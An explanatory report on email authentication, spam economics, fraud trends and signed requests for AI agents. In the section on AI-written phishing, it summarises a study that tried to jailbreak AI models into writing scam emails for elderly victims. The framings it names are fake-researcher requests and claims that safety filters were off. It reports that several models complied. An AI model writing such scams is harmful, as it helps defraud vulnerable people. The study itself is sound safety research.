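More recent data support this. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* analyses a daily scan of the million most popular web domains. In July 2026, 458,467 of them had a DMARC record, but only 46.9 per cent of those records set a policy of quarantining or rejecting all failing mail, and that share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in a month. The most common record, found on 58,064 domains, was the bare minimum, with no address for reports. The very popular domains do better, as Chenard's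 scan of the top 100,000 showed. In *From Matrix to Metrics*, Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) followed a similar list daily for eight months and found domains moving towards stricter settings.

### Why a requirement worked where advice had not

A domain owner who adopts DMARC mostly protects other people from forged mail and risks losing some genuine mail through a setup mistake, so few owners adopted it at first. Länge and colleagues cite studies that put adoption below 5 per cent before 2019 and at about 50 per cent among popular domains by 2025. Adoption was already growing before Google and Yahoo introduced their mandates, but Berezin's data show a clear jump when they did.

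Better evidence comes from how senders treated the recommendations issued alongside the rules. All three companies require a DMARC record but only recommend collecting reports. Large numbers of senders published the record without collecting reports, although they received both instructions at the same time. They evidently responded to the threat of having their mail kept out of the inbox much more than to the advice.

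That threat was serious because so much mail goes to so few companies. In Validity's data, 48.5 per cent of marketing mail went to Gmail, 16.8 per cent to Microsoft, 14.0 per cent to Yahoo and AOL (which Yahoo runs) and 3.8 per cent to Apple. A shop whose mail Gmail refuses therefore loses about half its audience. Yahoo's reach is also growing because, according to Unspam's *2026 Email Deliverability Report* (2026), AT&T's consumer domains now use its servers and Comcast is moving its customers' mailboxes there.

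Counts of domains give lower figures. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Patringenaru, 2021) summarises a University of California San Diego study of which company handled mail for popular domains. *State of Email DNS 2026* (Rob, 2026) counted 30.3 million domains of every kind, many of them small sites whose mailboxes came with their web hosting.

| Source and date | What it counts | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
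| Validity, 2024 | marketing messages, by recipient's provider | 48.5% | 16.8% |
| Patringenaru, June 2021 | popular domains | 28.5% | 10.8% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | top million domains, those that receive mail | 21.8% | 16.8% |
| Rob, May 2026 | 30.3 million domains | 12.0% | 9.6% |

Validity's count is the most relevant to the sender rules, because the rules protect personal mailboxes and the other surveys count domains, giving a domain with one mailbox the same weight as a domain with 100,000. Domain counts better show who still runs a mail server. In Berezin's data, the share of mail-receiving domains that ran their own fell from 44.6 per cent in 2016 to 22.4 per cent by July 2026.

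It also helped that the rules fell on businesses that receivers could identify. A company with a newsletter has a domain it wants to keep, and someone on its staff or at its mailing service can edit the DNS records. One mailing service could fix the problem for thousands of senders, and it had reason to, because its customers would leave if their mail stopped arriving. Spammers could also comply, and often did, but as more legitimate bulk mail carries authentication, receivers that refuse unauthenticated bulk mail reject fewer legitimate messages by mistake.

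### The burden on small operators

People who run their own mail servers have complained for years that large providers reject or hide their messages and won't say why. Sean Kamath, who runs two servers for family use, commented under Berezin's article that Google usually marks their mail as spam and that Hotmail, a Microsoft service, claims the server is on a blocklist. Berezin replied that the blocklist is almost always Microsoft's internal one, which outsiders can't look up. Microsoft has a form for requesting removal, but it keeps moving the form, and requests sometimes work and sometimes get silence or a canned reply.

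Small operators mostly run into the providers' reputation systems, whose criteria are secret, rather than the 2024 and 2025 rules. Someone who writes to a few dozen people a day is far below the rules' threshold of 5,000 messages, and the published rules come with error codes that identify the fault. The secrecy of the reputation systems can also discourage good practice. Kamath has considered a stricter DMARC policy but fears it would make delivery worse.

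Microsoft's new rules also affected some people who had done nothing wrong. In the comments on Microsoft's announcement, one sender reported that Outlook.com was refusing its mail for lack of authentication even though SPF, DKIM and DMARC all passed. Another user suggested that the domains might not be aligned, but a DMARC pass rules that out. A third wrote that the changes were stopping trusted companies from reaching their customers, and that the companies' email providers could hardly find anyone at Microsoft to talk to. The owner of a personal domain that forwards mail to Outlook.com bought event tickets, never received the message needed to open them, and blamed Microsoft. This is plausible, because forwarding usually breaks SPF and Microsoft requires both SPF and DKIM to pass. These individual complaints don't show how common such failures are, though Microsoft has acknowledged a separate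 fault that led it to reject some IP addresses at higher rates.

A refused sender can ask the provider to reconsider, but none of the three companies describes a way to appeal to anyone outside the company. Google considers requests only from bulk senders who meet every requirement. Yahoo accepts requests from senders who are having trouble and may adjust their reputation, but it does not guarantee any result.

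Some of the pressure on small servers may also increase the concentration of email that makes this pressure possible. *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024), a paper mainly about social networks, suggests that large providers' silent blocking of IP addresses may push people towards those same providers. According to *Heads in the Clouds* (2021), universities that outsource their email may also outsource the decision about which messages reach their staff and students.

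The large mailbox providers' requirements go beyond the public standard, which raises the question of who should write the rules. The IETF develops email standards in public, and under its DMARC standard a message passes if either SPF or DKIM succeeds and aligns. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft require bulk senders to have both, and Google expects eventually to require that both align. If it does, senders will have to comply even though the standard doesn't require it.

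The providers say they ask for very little. Kumaran calls the requirements "basic email hygiene" and says that many senders already met most of them, that they rest on open standards, and that every receiver benefits once a sender complies. Microsoft argues for starting with large senders because they affect the most people, and concedes that no system eliminates spam entirely. The companies also don't sell exemptions. Google doesn't accept requests from email services to let their mail through, and Yahoo has no list of guaranteed senders.

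This is a good defence of the published rules, which take an honest business a few hours or days to meet and leave it better protected against forgery. It doesn't answer Kamath, though. A provider can't reveal everything about its filters without helping spammers, but it could tell a family server's owner that the address is on an internal list and have a person review the case. That would cost money, and losing a few messages from small servers is unlikely to lose the provider customers.

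### The legal route

The United States had tried to deal with spam by law 20 years earlier. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 banned deceptive subject lines and some of the methods spammers used to collect addresses and send mail. It also required every commercial message to include a postal address and a way to opt out, but it didn't require senders to get permission first. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, became the main enforcer, alongside internet service providers.

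Rebecca Coyne gives a critical history of the Act in *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (2026), an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*. Before the Act passed, 36 states had their own spam laws. Twenty-two required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line, 26 let recipients sue, and California and Delaware banned unsolicited commercial email. The federal Act overrode nearly all of these state rules except those on deception. Recipients lost the right to sue, and the FTC got no extra money or staff to enforce the Act. The technology company MX Logic found that 97 per cent of spam still broke the law in 2004. Enforcement never stopped entirely, and Validity lists a record FTC fine under the Act among the events of 2024.

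Congress had also asked the FTC to plan a national do-not-email registry, like the one that lets Americans opt out of telemarketing calls. In June 2004 the FTC advised against it. The agency could not enforce a registry without a reliable way to tell who had sent a message, and spammers might use the registry as a list of working addresses. The FTC urged the industry to develop authentication first.

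Coyne argues that spam could have been governed. Legislators treated it as ordinary advertising and relied on people to opt out, which makes little sense when sending costs almost nothing. They also shut down the states' experiments, to the relief of marketers who disliked having different rules in each state. Responsibility then passed to individuals and to companies like Google, and people came to see this as inevitable. Coyne sees the same thing happening in the campaign to override state laws on AI, whose supporters also complain of a "patchwork".

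Coyne is right that Congress chose the Act's weaknesses, since it could have funded the FTC and let recipients sue. It's less clear that a stronger law would have stopped much spam. Coyne doesn't show that any of the 36 state laws reduced it, and admits the states might not have found a complete solution. Senders who ignored the Act while hiding behind hijacked computers, often abroad, would probably have ignored a stricter law too. Gmail can refuse their messages without finding them or proving anything in court.

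The FTC's advice on the registry suggests a better version of Coyne's argument. By 2004 the government knew that authentication was missing, and it left the industry to develop it. The industry had usable standards within a few years but didn't make all three compulsory for bulk senders until 2024. A law requiring American companies to authenticate their bulk mail would have applied to much the same identifiable businesses as Google's rules did, possibly many years sooner. A company that objected to the law could also have gone to court.

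## How much spam was stopped, and why some remains

The share of email that is spam has roughly halved since 2010, and the largest mailbox providers keep almost all spam out of inboxes. Reported losses from email fraud, however, are still growing. Google's figure of 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages doesn't measure how much spam people received or what it cost them.

### Spam sent

The best-known figures for the peak years come from MessageLabs, Symantec's email-filtering service. According to Symantec's *MessageLabs '09 Report* (2009), spam made up 81.2 per cent of email in 2008 and 87.7 per cent in 2009, when spammers sent an average of 107 billion messages a day. The MessageLabs average for 2010 was 89.1 per cent, according to DShield's *2010 A Look Back*. The monthly figure peaked at 92.2 per cent that August, after spammers began using a new version of the Rustock botnet.

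For 2025, Kaspersky (2026), a security company, puts the share at 44.99 per cent. The two companies measure different traffic, so the change of source may explain part of the gap between 89 and 45 per cent. But Kaspersky's own figures also fell. The World Economic Forum's *Where does the world's spam come from?* (2016) reports a drop of almost 12 percentage points since 2014. Bisson (2018) gives Kaspersky's figure for 2017 as 56 per cent, 1.68 points lower than in 2016. Security MEA's *The Hidden Dangers Lurking In Your Inbox* gives 45.60 per cent for 2023.

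| Year | Spam as a share of email | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 81.2% | MessageLabs |
| 2009 | 87.7% | MessageLabs |
| 2010 | 89.1% | MessageLabs |
| 2016 | about 58% | Kaspersky |
| 2017 | 56% | Kaspersky |
| 2023 | 45.60% | Kaspersky |
| 2025 | 44.99% | Kaspersky |

A single month's figure is a poor guide to spam's share of email. Nominet's *Spam* quotes figures from the data company Statista of 71.1 per cent for May 2014, 52.8 per cent for September 2015 and 61.25 per cent for September 2016.

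Percentages also make the change look smaller than it is. A spam share of 89.1 per cent means about 820 spam messages for every 100 legitimate ones, and a share of 44.99 per cent means 82. But the share can also fall if legitimate mail increases. Symantec's count of daily spam messages, which more than halved around the end of 2010, is better evidence that spammers sent less.

### Spam delivered

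Kumaran says that Gmail stops more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware from reaching inboxes, and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. If both figures cover the same mail, at most 15 million unwanted messages a day get through. Spread over 2.5 billion users, that is one message per person every five or six months. Kumaran doesn't explain how Google calculated the percentage, and Google can only count the spam that its filters or its users recognise, so it would miss a forged invoice that fools both. The percentage also doesn't cover wanted mail that Gmail blocks by mistake.

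An independent test suggests that the claim is plausible for ordinary bulk spam. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, infiltrated the Storm botnet and added their own test accounts to the lists of addresses it was spamming. About 7 in 100,000 of its pharmacy advertisements reached the inbox at Gmail, 2 in 100,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filtering appliance at the researchers' university let through 131 in 100,000. The three webmail services were therefore stopping more than 99.9 per cent of this spam 15 years before Kumaran's announcement. But the test covered one botnet for a few weeks, and the researchers warn against using it to rank the services.

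Filters had been worse a few years earlier. Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), cite a 2003 magazine test in which the best commercial products let through six spam messages for every 100 legitimate ones. They estimated that the average user in 2004 was sent about 80 spam messages and 45 legitimate ones a day. Six per 100 legitimate messages is then about three spam messages a day, so the filters were stopping roughly 97 per cent of spam.

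Many smaller receivers had weaker defences than the big services. Kanich and colleagues compared 10,879 domains that Storm had targeted heavily and found many that seemed to have no effective defence. Each of these received only a small share of the spam, but together they gave spammers a sizeable audience.

### From advertising to fraud

Storm's two most common spam campaigns advertised pills and tried to infect more computers. Criminals can now make far more money from a few targeted messages. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier, often from a hijacked account or a look-alike domain, and asks an employee to make a payment. The fraud against the Indian bioscience company worked this way.

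*FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, a summary by the law firm Adams and Reese, says that the FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with losses of $3.046 billion, up from 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion in 2024. The average loss in 2025 was about $123,000. Only investment fraud cost victims more, at $8.6 billion according to the FBI, and much of that may not have involved email. These totals cover only reported cases, so some of the increase could come from more reporting.

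Many of these attacks get around the checks on senders. Kaspersky describes criminals who created organisations on OpenAI's platform and used its invitation feature to send scam messages from genuine OpenAI addresses. Others put fake forwarded emails into their messages to make a payment request look like part of a longer conversation. Some persuade the victim to continue by phone or on a messaging app, which the mailbox provider can't see. In Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025*, criminals who targeted hospitals registered domains that added "-insurance" or "-med" to the names of real institutions. They also labelled their messages as scanned by a security product.

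### Phishing written by AI

AI makes this kind of message easier to write, but there is less evidence on how much harm it adds. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) made 40 requests for scam messages to each of six AI models current in 2025. Some requests were blunt, some were presented as coming from a university researcher, and some included a claim that the model's safety filters were off. Claude and GPT-5 complied least often. Each of the other four complied with at least 70 per cent of at least one type of request. Meta's model wrote a phishing email even though the stated goal was to scam people for money.

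The researchers then sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people, or 11 per cent, clicked on a link. The experiment had no human-written emails for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI writes better phishing than criminals do. Clicking is often the first step towards a loss, but it isn't a loss in itself. The true risk could be higher than 11 per cent, since the volunteers knew they were in a study about email and may have been unusually careful. The experiment does show that a criminal with no writing skill could get usable text from a chatbot in 2025.

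The FBI first reported AI-related fraud separately in its report for 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, it received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, about a twentieth of the headline total. These figures cover every kind of AI-related fraud, including fraud that didn't involve email. They could also be much too low, because victims often can't know whether AI wrote a message.

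Mailbox providers use AI as well, and Google credits a language model with blocking 20 per cent more spam. Heiding and Lermen doubt that filters can rely on the text alone, because a fraudulent message can match an honest one word for word, and criminals can rewrite a message until it gets past the filter. They recommend cryptographic proof of who sent a message, and identity checks on people who buy domains. The identity checks matter more for look-alike domains, which already pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC, because each new domain would be harder to get.

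### What a spammer earns

Spam persists because it can pay even when almost nobody responds. A simple formula shows when:

```
profit = messages sent × share delivered × response rate
         × margin per sale − sending cost
```

Until 2008, nobody outside the spam business had a good measurement of the response rate. Kanich and colleagues got one by changing the links in real spam. The Storm botnet's infected machines fetched their instructions through other infected machines, called proxies. The researchers ran eight proxies and altered the instructions passing through them, so that messages the botnet was going to send anyway linked to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. Visitors could fill a shopping basket but got an error message when they tried to check out. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale, although some of those people might not have completed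 the purchase.

| Stage, 21 March to 15 April 2008 | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server | about 82.7 million (23.8%) |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |

The 28 baskets were worth $2,731.88, or about $98 each. A spammer working for an affiliate programme would typically have kept up to half, say $49. Botnet owners were charging a little under $80 to send a million messages, which comes to about $27,800 for this campaign. One sale for every 2.95 million accepted messages then gives:

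```
347.6 million × 23.8% × (1 / 2.95 million) × $49 − $27,800
= about −$26,400
```

Here "delivered" means accepted by the mail server. Many of those messages then went to spam folders, which partly explains the tiny response rate.

A spammer who rented the botnet would therefore have lost heavily. To break even, the spammer would have had to pay only about $4 per million messages, a twentieth of the going rate. Since the spam kept coming, Kanich and colleagues think that Storm's operators were probably sending it for themselves. Only the operators had a reason to send the messages that spread Storm's own malware, and the pharmacy campaign used the same sort of address list as those messages. If the operators did run the campaign, their main expense would have been the wages of two or three good programmers.

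The researchers estimate that they intercepted about 1.5 per cent of Storm's activity. On that basis, the whole campaign took in around $7,000 a day and could have brought in $3.5 million in a year of continuous operation. They call this speculation, and it rests on only 28 sales. They also caution against applying the response rate to other kinds of spam.

In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) used this kind of infiltration research to estimate that spammers and the shops they advertised had worldwide revenue of about $200 million a year. They put the cost to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion a year, or about $100 for every dollar of revenue. The full ratio must have been higher, because the cost figure covers only the United States.

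Business email compromise has a very different ratio of losses to criminal gains, because most of what the victim loses goes to the criminal. The losses reported to the FBI for 2025 are about 15 times Rao and Reiley's estimate for the entire trade in spam-advertised goods, before adjusting for inflation. They came from fewer than 25,000 reported cases, too few to noticeably change a count of spam messages.

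### How filters and cheap writing change the sum

If receivers had accepted only a tenth as much of Storm's pharmacy spam, sales would have dropped from 28 to about three, and the break-even price of sending from $4 to 40 cents per million messages. A botnet's owner can make up for this by sending more, because extra messages cost the owner almost nothing, but for someone who rents the botnet, each extra message adds to the loss.

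Kanich and colleagues note that filters pushed spammers to send more messages and to make each one slightly different. This helps explain why spam reached its highest share of email in 2010, when the large providers' filters were already very good. The amount of spam sent is therefore a poor measure of how well filters work. Better filters can increase the volume for years while reducing spammers' income, until that income no longer pays the programmers.

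Targeted fraud has much higher margins, and until recently it also had much higher costs per message. Take a criminal who sends 1,000 tailored messages to company accounts departments and collects $100,000 from one in every 1,000 that arrive. Someone who researches and writes the messages by hand might spend two hours on each, at $20 an hour. An AI system might do it for 10 cents. The numbers are invented, apart from the size of the payment, which is close to the average loss in the FBI's figures:

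| Cost per message | Share delivered | Expected result for 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 50% | gains $10,000 |
| $40 | 5% | loses $35,000 |
| 10 cents | 50% | gains $49,900 |
| 10 cents | 5% | gains $4,900 |

When each message costs $40, filters make the fraud unprofitable once they stop more than 60 per cent of the messages. At 10 cents a message, they have to stop more than 99.9 per cent. Google claims to stop that share of spam as a whole, but tailored messages from accounts with a good reputation are the hardest to catch.

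Cheaper writing also makes it profitable to target poorer victims, including private individuals, with personal messages. If half the messages are delivered and the response rate stays the same, a criminal who spends $40 on each message has to take $80,000 from a victim to break even, while one who spends 10 cents needs only $200.

The example ignores the cost of collecting and hiding the money, which AI may not reduce nearly as much. Banks can still interfere at that stage. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's experiment told them he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

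### Why senders don't pay in computing time

If a spammer earns a few dollars per million messages, even a tiny charge per message should make spamming unprofitable. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring senders to use computing time on each message instead of charging them money. Adam Back later came up with the same idea independently and called his version Hashcash.

The sender's computer hashes the recipient's address, the time and a number, changing the number until the hash begins with enough zero bits to meet the receiver's requirement. Each extra zero bit doubles the average number of attempts, so the receiver can set the difficulty by choosing how many to require. Checking the answer takes a single hash. Because the answer contains the address and the time, a spammer can't reuse it for another recipient or send it again much later.

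Laurie and Clayton estimated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They assumed a spammer who buys computers, each costing about $1 a day in 2004, including the purchase price. Spammers were charging around 0.005 cents per message but had once charged 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought advertisers with high profit margins could afford that price again. To make spam unprofitable even at 0.1 cents, allowing for a modest wage for the spammer, the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds, which would limit each machine to 2,000 messages a day.

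An average computer sent only about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists. This left a margin of about a factor of eight after allowing for spammers buying fast machines, since even the best puzzles of the time ran four times faster on some computers than on others.

Hijacked computers reduced the margin further. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million of them. To cut spam to 1 per cent of legitimate email, each hijacked machine would have to be limited to 250 messages a day, so the puzzle for each message would have to take nearly six minutes. That left a margin of about a factor of four.

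Many honest people send more than four times the average amount of email. Laurie and Clayton examined the logs of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent sent too much in a day, depending on which limit applied. An hourly limit would have affected between 5 and 13 per cent, because people tend to switch on a computer and send several messages at once, while a spammer's machine runs all night.

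The Storm experiment suggests that the first part of this analysis was too pessimistic, at least for pharmacy spam. If a million messages bring in $4, a computer that costs $1 a day must send about 250,000 messages a day to pay for itself, and a puzzle that takes about a third of a second per message would prevent that. The part about hijacked computers still holds, because the owner of a botnet like Storm pays for neither the machines nor the electricity. The puzzle also wouldn't stop a fraudster who sends 1,000 tailored messages, because even at six minutes per message, one computer could finish in about four days.

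Debin Liu and Jean Camp still defended proof of work in a 2006 paper, *Proof of Work can Work*, which CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* discusses. They would give easy puzzles to senders with a good reputation and hard puzzles to suspicious ones. This spares honest people, but the receiver first needs a reliable reputation system, and with one it can simply refuse the bad senders. Laurie and Clayton expected such combinations to be complicated and fragile.

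### Which measure deserves the credit?

The requirements that Google and Yahoo introduced in 2024 can't explain much of the fall in spam sent, because Kaspersky's figure only went from 45.60 per cent in 2023 to 44.99 per cent in 2025. DMARC can't explain most of the fall either, because fewer than 5 per cent of domains had adopted it before 2019, and Kaspersky's figure was already down to 56 per cent in 2017. SPF and DKIM are older and could have contributed, but they identify senders and don't by themselves stop anyone from sending.

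Cutting off hosts had clear short-term effects. After McColo lost its connections, the MessageLabs figure fell as low as 73.3 per cent in February 2009, but by May it had returned to 90.4 per cent. The more lasting drop began around the end of 2010, soon after the Spamit pharmacy programme closed and before Microsoft seized Rustock's servers. The campaign against merchants' bank accounts followed in 2011 and 2012.

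This order of events fits the break-even formula. Filters had already reduced the return on each message to almost nothing, so when the shops ran into trouble, there was little money left to pay for a botnet. But this is an inference from the timing, and other things changed in the same years. McCoy and colleagues compared merchant accounts with and without complaints, which gave strong evidence that complaints closed accounts, but they didn't measure how much spam fell as a result.

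Blocklists and content filters probably did the most to reduce the amount of spam delivered. They kept the Storm botnet's messages out of inboxes in 2008, when few domains authenticated their mail. Of about 41,000 infected machines that reported back on their deliveries, 81 per cent were on the CBL, a blocklist. Most of these had already been listed, typically for four days, when the researchers first saw them receive instructions to send spam. The rest were typically listed within an hour and a half after that. Most domains accepted less mail from a machine once it was listed.

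Even in this close study, Kanich and colleagues could not tell whether blocklisting or filtering had caused the drop, because filters were learning to recognise a machine's messages while the machine was getting onto the blocklist. The large providers also reached similar results in different ways. Hotmail refused most of Storm's spam at the server, while Gmail accepted a good part of it and then put it in the spam folder.

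How much spam each check is credited with stopping also depends on the order in which a receiver runs them. Suppose that out of 1,000 spam messages, a blocklist would catch 800, a content filter would catch 950, and 10 would escape both. If the blocklist runs first, it stops 800 and the filter stops 190. If the filter runs first, it stops 950 and the blocklist stops 40. The same 10 messages get through either way, but whichever check runs first appears to matter more.

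Authentication is even harder to assess, because much of its value comes through the reputation systems that rely on it. Kumaran says that after Google began to require some authentication in 2022, Gmail blocked malicious mail "with higher precision". This suggests that Gmail let less spam through and also wrongly blocked less legitimate mail, which a percentage of spam blocked wouldn't show.

A large provider could measure how much each check contributes by leaving it out for a small random sample of messages, then recording what the remaining checks caught and what users reported. This would work well for bulk spam, where there are millions of messages to compare, but badly for business email compromise, because successful frauds are rare and victims may take weeks to notice them. Reported losses from that fraud have also not declined, so there is no reduction to attribute to any of these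 measures.

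## Signed requests: sender authentication for AI agents

Email authentication helped against spam mainly by giving receivers a domain whose behaviour they could record. A website that wants to keep similar records on AI agents must first know who operates them. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, lets automated clients sign their web requests much as mail servers sign messages with DKIM.

### Why names and addresses aren't enough

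Browsers, search-engine crawlers and many agents fetch web pages using the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP). A request usually includes a User-Agent line that names the software sending it. Like the From line of an email, this line is free text that anyone can copy. An honest agent may also have a reason to leave its own name out. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of Web Bot Auth, gives the example of an agent that works through the Chromium browser and presents itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

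A website also sees the IP address of the connecting machine. In the 1990s this was one of the few things a mail server could rely on, and it is still hard to fake. But it reveals little about an agent on a rented cloud server, because the address belongs to the cloud company, which may assign it to another customer next week. An agent's operator can buy a block of addresses, but this is slow and expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner. Operators could agree on a password with each website, but this is practical only with a few partners.

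Meta's personal agent, Muse, browses and shops for people from cloud servers. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Muse did not identify itself until October 2026, so shops and publishers had trouble telling it apart from impostors.

### One signed request

Suppose a company runs a travel agent at assistant.example, and Jones asks it to find a flight on airline.example. As with DKIM, the company keeps a private key and publishes the matching public one, in this case in a key directory, a small file at a fixed address on its website:

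```
https://assistant.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory

{"keys": [{"kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519", "use": "sig",
           "kid": "poqkLGiymh...", "x": "JrQLj5P_89..."}]}
```

The public key is in "x", and "kid" is its thumbprint, a hash that serves as a short name for the key. The company must serve the file over HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, which lets a visitor confirm that it really comes from assistant.example. The agent then sends the airline this request:

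```
GET /flights HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
User-Agent: TravelAssistant/1.0
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1788264000;
    expires=1788264060;keyid="poqkLGiymh...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:RdNFx5Bj6au3...:
```

| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| GET /flights | the agent wants the page at this path |
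| Host | the website it is asking |
| User-Agent | the name the agent goes by, which this signature doesn't cover |
| Signature-Agent | where the airline can find the public key |
| Signature-Input, in brackets | what the signature covers: the airline's domain, the method (GET), the path and the Signature-Agent entry |
| created, expires | noon UTC on 1 September 2026 and one minute later, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
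| keyid | the thumbprint of the key |
| tag | marks the signature as Web Bot Auth, so that a site can ignore signatures made for other purposes |
| Signature | the signature itself |

To make the signature, the agent's software writes out the covered parts as lines of text, adds the contents of Signature-Input, and signs the result:

```
"@authority": airline.example
"@method": GET
"@path": /flights
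"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://assistant.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "@method" ... tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The airline's server takes these steps:

1. It reads the three signature headers and can refuse the request if they are malformed.
2. It checks the tag and the expiry time.
3. It looks in its own records for a key with this thumbprint from assistant.example. If it has none, it fetches the directory.
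4. It rebuilds the lines of text from the request it received and uses the key to check the signature. If anyone has changed a covered part, the check fails.
5. It treats the request as verified, invalid or, if it couldn't obtain the key, unverified.

In the third step, the server has to look for the address and the thumbprint together. If it searched by thumbprint alone, an attacker could send a request signed in the name of attacker.example, so that the server stored the attacker's key. The attacker could then sign a second request with the same key but name assistant.example. The server would find the key in its records, accept the signature and blame the travel company for whatever the attacker did. The company couldn't prevent this, because the server would never have looked at the company's directory.

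Meunier and Major require agents to sign less than this example includes. An agent must sign either the website's domain or the full address of the page, along with the Signature-Agent entry and the four values that follow the brackets. The method and path are optional. The signature covers the body of a request, such as the contents of an order form, only if the agent adds a hash of it. Most automated requests just fetch a page, and hashing would prevent agents from sending data as they produce it.

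### Copied signatures and stolen keys

If an agent signs only the website's domain, anyone who sees one of its requests can reuse the signature on that site, with any path and any body, until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, recommends about a minute. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) says this is because Cloudflare doesn't check whether it has seen a signature's one-time number before.

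A thief who gets the private key can do more damage, and the draft has no way to revoke a key. The operator can remove the stolen key from the directory and publish a new one, but each website keeps accepting the old key until its stored copy of the directory expires. Websites may keep a copy of the draft's sample directory for one day, so a thief could pose as the operator for up to a day after the operator removed the key.

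Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only measure that works faster. But a short lifetime limits only the use of a copied signature, because a thief with the key can make a new signature whenever the old one expires.

A routine key change doesn't cause this problem. Websites identify an operator by the address of its key directory, not by the key, so the operator can publish a new key alongside the old one, switch to it, and keep its history with each site.

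### Comparison with DKIM

| | DKIM | Web Bot Auth |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the public key | DNS, under the signing domain | a file on a website |
| What the sender must sign | the From line and a hash of the body | the website's domain or the page's full address, and the Signature-Agent entry |
| Whom the signature names | the domain in the "d" tag | the web address that publishes the key |
| Is the recipient covered? | no | yes, at least the website's domain |
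| Expiry time | optional | required |

Covering the recipient is an improvement over DKIM because it prevents replay attacks, in which an attacker reuses one signature for other recipients. A Web Bot Auth signature made for airline.example is useless at any other site. Email engineers are now trying to add the same protection with DKIM2. Keeping keys in a web file also avoids the limits on DNS answers that cause trouble for SPF and DKIM. However, a minimal Web Bot Auth signature doesn't protect the body of a request, unlike a DKIM signature, which normally protects the message body.

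A fraudster can get a valid signature equally easily under either scheme, by registering a domain and publishing a key. Meunier and Major accept that an operator can abandon one address and start again at another. They designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. The signature doesn't depend on the model behind the agent, so someone running a downloaded open-weight model can sign requests just as OpenAI can.

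### What DMARC has that agents lack

Web Bot Auth has no real equivalent of DMARC's alignment rule, its published policies or its reports to domain owners.

Suppose a company that copies fares from airline websites sends requests to airline.example with the name TravelAssistant in the User-Agent line. If it signs them with the key for its own domain, scraper.example, the signature is valid. *Web Bot Auth*, from specification.website, warns developers that the signature doesn't have to cover the User-Agent line. Nothing requires the name in that line to match the signing domain either. DMARC fixed the same problem in email by requiring the domain in the From address to align with the authenticated domain.

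The scraper can also leave its requests unsigned. The airline then can't tell whether they are forged, because it doesn't know whether the real travel agent signs everything. According to Meunier and Major, most web requests carry no signature, and a missing signature is not evidence of anything. They let each site decide what to do with unsigned requests, and their protocol gives the travel company no way to publish an instruction to refuse those sent in its name.

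This gap is harder to close than it was in email. The From line contains a domain, so a receiver knows where to look up the owner's policy. "TravelAssistant" isn't a domain, and nobody has to register such a name before using it, so the airline wouldn't know whom to ask.

A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), goes part of the way by proposing a "card" on which an operator can publish the User-Agent names it uses, its purpose, how many requests to expect and where to send complaints. A site with the card could check whether a signed request uses an expected name. Published lists of cards could also help the site find the operator behind a name, though the draft warns that malicious operators may claim details that aren't theirs. The card has no field where an operator can ask sites to refuse unsigned requests in its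 name. It gives a contact address, but sites don't send regular reports to it, so the travel company would learn about the scraper only if the airline chose to write.

Adding such a field would be easy, but few large operators could use it yet. An operator that signs only some of its requests, as Google does, would be asking sites to refuse the rest. Banks had a similar problem with DMARC, and used its reports to find the mail they had forgotten to authenticate. An operator that runs all its agents on its own servers should find the gaps more easily than a bank that uses several mailing services.

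### DigiCert's proposal

DigiCert, which sells digital certificates and DNS services, has proposed a system openly modelled on DMARC. *The Domain Is the Root of Trust* (Dickson, Rodriguez and Trinidad, 2026), a paper written for the market research firm IDC and hosted on DigiCert's website, describes the system. A company would publish a DNS record listing its authorised agents, the certificate authority that vouches for them, and what they may do, such as read data without changing it. A policy record would instruct receivers to end the session if an agent failed the checks.

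If an agent arrives at another company claiming to come from IBM, that company's gateway looks up the record at \_agentpolicy.ibm.com. It checks that DigiCert's certificate authority signed the agent's credential, that the credential is still valid, and that the record permits the action the agent requests. If any check fails, the gateway ends the session and logs the event. The system keeps monitoring an agent after admitting it. If the agent tries to contact an unauthorised domain, the DNS service blocks the lookup and the gateway ends the session.

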